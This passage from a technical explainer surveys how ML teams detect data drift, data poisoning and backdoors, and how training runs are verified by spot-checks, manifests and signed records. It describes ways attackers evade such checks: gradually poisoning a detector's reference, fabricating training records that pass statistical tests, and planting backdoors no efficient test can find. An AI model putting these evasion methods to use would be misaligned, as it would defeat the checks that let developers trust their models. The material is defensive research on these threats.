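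After a restart, when a new fault is more likely, an engineer can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero. With h at 5, detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes 6.4 steps instead of 10.4, while the time to a false alarm falls only from 465 steps to 430.

#### Why repeated p-values mislead

If an engineer runs an ordinary two-sample test at every step and raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 5%, false alarms accumulate over repeated checks, just as they do across many features. With independent tests, the first false alarm would come after 20 checks on average.

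Successive tests usually use overlapping data. If a test runs after each new example and uses the latest 100, consecutive tests share 99 examples, so their results are strongly correlated. Seldon warns that the false-positive rate is then unknown. Testing separate windows avoids the overlap, but long windows delay the alarm and short ones make the test unreliable.

Seldon's library includes sequential detectors, which let the user choose the average number of steps before a false alarm. The software then finds a suitable threshold by simulating many streams from the reference data. Ideally, the reference data has about ten times as many examples as the chosen number of steps, so an average of 10,000 steps would require about 100,000 examples.

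### Two methods from 2025

*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2025) describes a way to monitor the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outputs. For each new example, the method computes the gradient that would adjust the trained model to fit that example better. These gradients average zero over the training data. If the relationship changes, the average moves away from zero, and the method detects this by applying T² to an exponentially weighted average of the gradients.

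Setting the limit is difficult because the model is fitted to a finite sample. Wu and Apley resample the training data 100 times, refit the model each time, and use the examples left out of each resample to imitate future data. They then correct for the small number of examples left out.

In one test, a model learned a straight-line relationship from 2,000 examples. From the 201st new example onward, half the data followed a slightly different line. In a typical run, the alarm came at example 258. When the data did not change, the false-positive rate stayed close to the intended 0.1%. An earlier method, designed for much larger datasets, set its limit from half of the training data and had a false-positive rate above 6%.

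The method suits measuring new data deliveries with a finished model, because during training the average gradient is not zero and the weights change at every step. Refitting a large language model 100 times would also take far too much compute.

Tan and colleagues at American Express developed a test that uses fewer resources and needs no correct outputs. It divides the training data, a trusted reference set and the new data into small groups. It then measures each training group's distance from a reference group and from a group of new data, and uses a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. The user chooses the distance measure.

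The simulated data had 100 features, and each method used about the same amount of computation. At an intended false-positive rate of 5%, the measured rates were between 3% and 6%. The table shows the share of changes that three of the methods missed.

| Change in all 100 features | Grouped MMD | Grouped Kullback-Leibler divergence | Separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.03 standard deviations | 25% | 98% | 0% |
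| Variance rises by 5% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| Every pair gains a correlation of 0.07 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

Every method except MMD missed nearly all changes of at least one kind, and MMD missed most of the changes in variance. The separate tests did well on means and variances partly because they need little enough compute to run on 87,900 examples, compared with 10,000 for the other two methods. With only 5,000 examples, the separate tests missed 13% of the changes in the mean and 88% of the changes in variance.

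### When bad data enter the reference

These tests assume that the reference is sound. If a share p of the reference is bad, with every bad item D standard deviations from the normal mean, the bad items raise both the reference's mean and its standard deviation. Another item of the same kind then scores

(1 − p)D / √(1 + p(1 − p)D²)

which is always less than √((1 − p)/p), however large D is. When p is 10%, this maximum is 3. An alarm set at three standard deviations therefore can't detect a fault that already makes up 10% of the reference, no matter how extreme it is. Frequent faults at Instagram caused this kind of problem for GATE. A limit of six standard deviations fails at a share of just 2.7%, or four equal spikes in a window of 128 steps.

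Anomalies in the reference data distort a score based on the median and the median absolute deviation less than one based on the mean and standard deviation. If 10% of the reference lies 10 standard deviations from normal, another such item scores 2.8 with the mean and standard deviation and about 8.6 with the median version. Robust covariance estimation similarly reduces distortion when many features are scored together.

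Such methods may need a guess about how much of the reference data is bad. When Marchal and colleagues set their detector to treat 5% of its reference data as outliers, it flagged 6.1% of normal summaries. Lowering the setting to 0.1% reduced this to 0.1%, but a lower setting also makes the detector less likely to catch poisoning.

An attacker can contaminate a reference gradually. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes attacks on an anomaly detector that keeps retraining on incoming signals. The attacker sends signals that move in small steps towards the one they want the detector to accept. This worked for small changes, but larger ones always triggered an alert, either on a poisoned signal or on a clean validation sample. The validation sample served as a frozen reference, so it protects the detector only if the attacker can't alter it.

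Updating the reference less often gives an attacker fewer opportunities. Marchal and colleagues suggest that retraining every six months is much safer in this respect than retraining every day, if the features are stable enough. A team can also keep dated copies of its profiles. If it later discovers a fault, it can retest the data collected since then using a profile from before the fault began.

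### Was the change planned?

A change test can show that readings have changed, but it can't distinguish an unannounced legitimate change from tampering. If a supplier adds a new group of websites without telling anyone, the new material may look just as unusual as an attacker's. MIST has the same difficulty with legitimate model updates.

Marchal and colleagues investigated 20 computers whose summaries the detector had repeatedly flagged. Five were servers running routine maintenance, four ran rare but harmless software, three had only just joined the system, and three were installing or updating software or fixing problems. On another three, people were deliberately running malicious software or simulated attacks for security work. One was malfunctioning, and one showed nothing unusual. For most of this activity, only the people responsible for the computers could say whether it was expected.

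A log of planned changes gives an investigator some of that information in advance. For each change, the team records when it will happen, what it will affect, which readings should move and by how much, and who approved it. The log should cover software updates, restarts and new hardware as well as data, since the fault in the Celerity run began at a restart. The absence of an entry can also help rule out a cause. Marin's team knew that nobody had changed the data mix, so it could rule that out as the reason its training loss had shifted.

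An alarm that coincides with a logged change may still have a different cause. Suppose a team logs 10 changes in 10,000 steps and attributes any alarm in the 100 steps after each change to that change. Those periods cover 10% of the run, so about one in ten unrelated alarms would fall within them by chance, and the team would misattribute them. An attacker who knew the schedule could also time the tampering to fall within one of those periods.

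The team should therefore keep the monitor running during a planned change and check whether the readings move as predicted. If Arcee had planned only to add more code to the training data, for example, a sudden rise in duplicate documents would still need an explanation. Once someone has reviewed the new data, the team can build a new reference from it and keep the old one for comparison. An insider could write a false log entry to hide tampering, so a second person should approve each entry before the change, and nobody should be able to edit the log afterwards.

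## When do statistics show nothing, and what can be checked instead?

If an attacker's data looks like data that could have been collected honestly, a statistical test can't detect it unless the tester already knows something about the data or the attack. Developers can instead check where a file came from and whether a model really came from the claimed training run. These checks work even if the tampering looks normal, but they can't show that the original data was sound.

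### When a planted feature looks natural

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that backdoors can't be distinguished from ordinary features of the data without making assumptions. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. Models trained on these photographs became more likely to classify other things as cats when a hat was added. The same dataset could have come from an honest photographer who took many pictures of cats in hats, so a test that uses only the dataset would give the same result whether or not someone had tampered with it.

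The argument assumes that natural features can work as triggers, as they do in natural Trojans. For example, adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make an untampered model classify the whole picture as a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

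The argument also assumes that the tester doesn't know how clean data is distributed. A team with trusted data may know something about this, such as that cats in its earlier deliveries rarely wore hats. But Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work for every clean distribution and every attack, even with perfect knowledge of the clean distribution.

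Their proof gives a minimum dataset size. Suppose the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap by 0.1%, and the detector may be wrong at most 10% of the time. If K different examples are possible, the dataset must contain at least about √(0.0016K) examples. The table applies this formula to four public datasets.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Minimum dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2.2 million | about 60 |
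| Heart Disease (patient records) | 3 × 10¹³ | about 230,000 |
| Adult (census records) | 7 × 10²¹ | about 3.4 billion |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | about 10⁷³⁹⁸ | about 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

The birthday problem helps explain the square root. Suppose that all possible examples are equally likely in clean data, and that the attacker draws from a secret subset containing one in every thousand of them. Any single poisoned example could equally well be clean. Only repeats would reveal that some examples come from a smaller set, and repeats are unlikely until the number of draws from that set approaches the square root of its size.

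This is a worst case, and real photographs may never come close to it. Pichler and colleagues note that detectors can still work against particular attacks. Universal detection is also possible if clean and poisoned data cannot overlap, because the tester can flag anything that clean data would never contain.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume.

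| Assumption | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples have distinctive representations | Filters such as spectral signatures |
| The trigger is small or has a known form | A search for triggers of that form |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Removing examples that don't help the rest |
| Common features are enough for accurate predictions | A guarantee against a limited number of poisoned examples |

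Any of these can be false. For instance, many real datasets contain rare features that matter for accuracy, so a model that ignores every feature rare enough to be poison makes more mistakes.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. For example, one more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed, but one more photograph with grass in it makes little difference.

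They tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 in eight poisoning set-ups, training 100,000 small networks for each, usually on random halves of the data. In seven set-ups, the backdoor's estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, where 5% of the images were poisoned, the AUROC was only 0.61, because each half of the data contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead of half raised the AUROC to 0.99.

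Those figures used the true list of poisoned images. A defender has to search for the strongest feature without it, and the scores from that search had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.96. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of images and retrained, accuracy on images with the trigger was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in all eight set-ups. Ordinary accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, but their version of the spectral signatures filter left accuracy on triggered images at 31% or lower in three set-ups.

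Every dataset has a strongest feature, so finding it does not show that anyone planted it. Also, few developers could afford to train 100,000 copies of a large model.

### Detecting a trigger when someone uses it

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a different task, in which the defender examines each input as it arrives. They define it as a game:

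1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a sound model, f.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model, f*, that answers differently on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, either of two nearly identical models could be the backdoored version of the other, just as the cats in hats could have either history.

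The result depends on the VC dimension, d, of the class of models that the attacker may use. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a model giving each possible combination of yes and no answers. If the defender has unlimited computing power, their best possible success rate is below 100% by an amount proportional to dε, down to a minimum of 50%, the rate for guessing.

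Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in a million and the VC dimension d is 1,000. The defender collects the suspect model's answers to about 200,000 random inputs and uses them to predict its answer to the input being checked. The sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered answer. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the model's actual answer differs from the vote. With enough repeats, the proof guarantees a success rate of about 98.5%. If d were a million, it would guarantee nothing better than guessing. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, so for a large model the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change an extremely small share of answers.

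The VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs, so with unlimited computing power, defence is possible in much the same circumstances as learning. With realistic computing power, a program can efficiently defend any class of models that it can efficiently learn, but the reverse is not always true. For a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender can count the questions. Only about one random input in a million reaches a given answer that takes 20 questions, so an unusually long path is suspicious. This check requires no learning, but the proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

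Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that some classes of functions, including logic circuits of moderate size, are too complex for any efficient defence. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, also under cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect if it has to judge the whole model without seeing a trigger.

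An attacker who can only poison data has fewer options. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model has to learn from labelled examples how to recognise triggers. A defender with as many such examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too. In experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked well and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which usually means that someone has already discovered the backdoor, so the result is more useful for blocking a known backdoor than for finding an unknown one.

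### SciCheck's statistical layer

These limits apply to tests of finished datasets and models. A developer can also check whether training happened as described. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, November 2026) combines a statistical test with a partial repeat of the training.

A scientist first posts a plan, including the dataset, model design and settings, to a ledger that would reveal any later change. The scientist then trains the model, and a second scientist, the verifier, decides whether to accept the run. The verifier can't just retrain the model and compare the final weights, because two runs that follow the plan but start from different random weights end with different final weights.

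For the statistical test, the verifier trains a reference model under the same plan. Both scientists record at least 13 statistics at every step, including the loss, the gradient norm and the kurtosis of the gradient. A neural network trained on the verifier's record then looks for unusual steps in the other scientist's record. A simpler check compares the average effective signal, which for each step is

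η = (mean of the gradient's entries)² / (mean of their squares)

This is 1 if all the entries are equal and close to 0 if they mostly cancel out.

The effective signal responds strongly to one kind of tampering, in which someone reverses the sign of a random share s of the gradient's entries. Reversing a sign doesn't change an entry's square, so the bottom of the fraction stays the same. The mean becomes, on average,

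(1 − s) × mean − s × mean = (1 − 2s) × mean

and squaring it multiplies η by (1 − 2s)². Reversing 10% of the signs leaves 64% of the effective signal, reversing 30% leaves 16%, and reversing half leaves almost nothing.

The check rejects a run whose average effective signal is below 40% of the verifier's. According to the formula, it should start to catch this tampering when between 14% and 18% of signs are reversed, depending on the type of network. In the experiments, it caught every run with 30% or 50% of signs reversed. With 10% reversed, it caught 29% of runs for one type of network and none for the other two.

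Nguyen and colleagues also tested three anomaly detectors on fabricated records, in which the scientist had skipped part of the training and filled the gap with realistic values based on the run's own genuine statistics. These values looked normal because they came from normal training, and they contained no evidence of whether anyone had done the remaining computation. None of the detectors had an AUROC above 0.56 on any type of network, although one had scored 0.98 or higher on runs with poisoned labels for two of the three network types.

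### The spot-check

The other layer repeats some of the computation. It follows proof-of-learning, in which the trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them so that someone else can rerun parts of the training.

SciCheck divides a run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment, the scientist saves the starting checkpoint, the list of batches and the final weights. At the end of each epoch, or pass through the data, the scientist builds a Merkle tree by repeatedly combining the hashes of these records in pairs until a single hash remains. Posting that hash to the ledger commits the scientist to every record, and the verifier can later check any one of them without receiving the rest.

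The verifier then picks segments at random and reruns them from their starting checkpoints. Small rounding differences are normal, so the verifier first measures them by rerunning parts of the reference model's training and sets a tolerance somewhat above them. A segment fails if the distance between its recorded and recomputed final weights exceeds this tolerance.

If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

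1 − (1 − s)^k

because each check has at most a 1 − s chance of landing on a genuine segment. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance rises quickly as the fabricated share falls.

| Fabricated share | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the scientist can't predict which segments will be checked before committing to the whole run, and that a fabricated segment always fails when checked. In the experiments, one partly fabricated segment passed because 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and that verifier's tolerance was loose.

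### What the experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters in 2,700 runs. The main experiment had 1,620 runs, and the other 1,080 tested changes to the verifier's training. The malicious runs had reversed gradient signs, poisoned labels or fabricated sections, each at severities of 10%, 30% and 50%. The spot-check used ten segments.

Accuracy is given as an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of rejected runs that were malicious, with recall, the share of malicious runs that were rejected:

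F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40.

| Network and task | F1 | Honest runs rejected | Runs with 10% fabricated that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, particle collisions | 0.966 | 0% | 38% |
| Convolutional network, cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 0.976 | 0% | 31% |

The system rejected every run with reversed signs or poisoned labels. It missed only fabricated runs. The formula predicts that up to 35% of runs that are 10% fabricated will pass ten checks.

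Nearly all of this accuracy came from the spot-check. Alone, the spot-check matched the full system on two types of network and did slightly better on the convolutional one, with an F1 of 0.922, because the statistical layer had rejected some honest runs there. The statistical layer alone scored only 0.43 to 0.61, even after the researchers tuned its thresholds. That layer is most useful when no checkpoints are available, and it relies on the scientist reporting the statistics truthfully.

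Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier has to train the reference model. After that, each spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds. Discarding unneeded checkpoints after each epoch reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

### Can re-execution work for large models?

Nobody has shown that SciCheck works on large models. Its tests used one dataset per type of network and did not include the ledger or trainers who design their records to pass a rerun. Other researchers have shown that trainers can do this with proof-of-learning. The protocol also doesn't yet check that the segments join into one continuous run ending in the submitted model.

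The computation for the spot-check itself would be manageable, because 29 segments of 50 steps are only 1.8% of an 80,000-step run. But the reference model would double the computation needed for training, and storing the checkpoints would be a problem. A checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model with Adam's two running averages takes about 384 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, so saving one every 50 steps would take about 600 terabytes over the run. Deleting checkpoints after each epoch may not help much, because language models often see most of their training data only once.

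*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested re-execution on larger models, including fine-tuning of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The main difficulty was that different processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258.

They therefore measured how much gradients differed between honest runs on ten kinds of processor, and used the results to set a tolerance. After calibration on 100 steps, the check rejected at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps. With the tolerance tripled, it caught every instance of four kinds of deviation, including skipping a tenth of a batch and training at lower precision than agreed. A tolerance set on one dataset was less reliable on another, where it rejected 1.1% of honest intervals.

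The system saved checkpoints up to 2,000 steps apart, which reduced storage almost 2,000-fold. It added 14.3% overhead to training, excluding calibration, and it relies on most of the verifiers being honest. In the main tests on Qwen3, only about 25 million of its weights were trained, so the system is still untested on pretraining a large model from scratch.

If the software gives identical results on every machine, checkpoints can be compared exactly, without a tolerance. *Verde* (2025) describes how to settle a dispute between two trainers who get different results from the same program. A referee compares hashes of their checkpoints to find the interval in which they first differ. The trainers rerun only that interval with more frequent checkpoints, and the process repeats until it isolates a single step. With 100 checkpoints at each level, they repeat about 1% of the training. The method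 identifies the error only if at least one trainer followed the program correctly.

Random spot-checks are a poor defence against a small, targeted change. In SciCheck's experiments, the chance of checking any particular segment was only 1.5% to 12%. If one of 10,000 segments has been altered, a verifier would have to check 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

### Signatures, manifests and model hashes

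Other records can show where a file came from, and checking them doesn't require repeating any training. A publisher can sign a checkpoint's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the hash came from that publisher. Audits that need a trustworthy reference, such as the one for refusals, can use a signed checkpoint. But a signature, like a plain hash, can't reveal a flaw that was already in the file when it was hashed.

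A data manifest lists every file in a dataset with its hash, source and date, and ideally the version of the code that processed it. Comparing the manifest with the files used in training reveals any that are missing, added or replaced. Recording the code version could have shown Marin's team that an outdated script had produced the bundle with the leaked test questions.

A signed training record shows which run produced a checkpoint. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the verifier confirms that the record came from a known version of the training program, that the checkpoint's hash appears in the record, and that a recorded training step gives the same result when repeated. Some such systems rely on secure hardware to sign the record, but Su and colleagues caution that this hardware has its own weaknesses.

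An ordinary hash of a whole checkpoint file can show that the file changed, but not which part. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (Yang and Chen, 2025) describes a hash that can locate the change. The method divides the weights into 100 or 450 blocks, averages each block, and puts the result through a formula that turns tiny differences into large ones. Comparing this hash with the original's shows which blocks have changed. On eight small image networks, the method located 99.6% to 100% of the altered blocks, compared with 31% to 95% without the formula. The alterations were all random noise, so the results don't show how well it would locate deliberate edits. An engineer could also take an ordinary cryptographic hash of each block, which would detect any change.

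| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed checkpoint | A file swapped or altered after signing, or a false reference | A flaw that was there before signing |
| Data manifest | Missing, added, replaced or outdated files | Bad content in a listed file |
| Block-by-block hash | Which parts of a checkpoint changed | Whether the change is harmful |
| Signed training record | A checkpoint that did not come from the declared run | Poison in the declared data |
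| Re-execution | Skipped or altered training in the segments checked | Changes in other segments, and poison in the declared data |

Suppose a supplier delivers a file containing 250 poisoned documents, and the developer accepts it. The manifest would list the file correctly, re-execution would reproduce the training exactly, and the developer would sign a checkpoint with a backdoor. Only examining the documents or the model's behaviour could reveal the problem. But if someone later discovered the poison, the manifest and training record would show which checkpoints were trained on that file, and the team could go back to the last one that was not.
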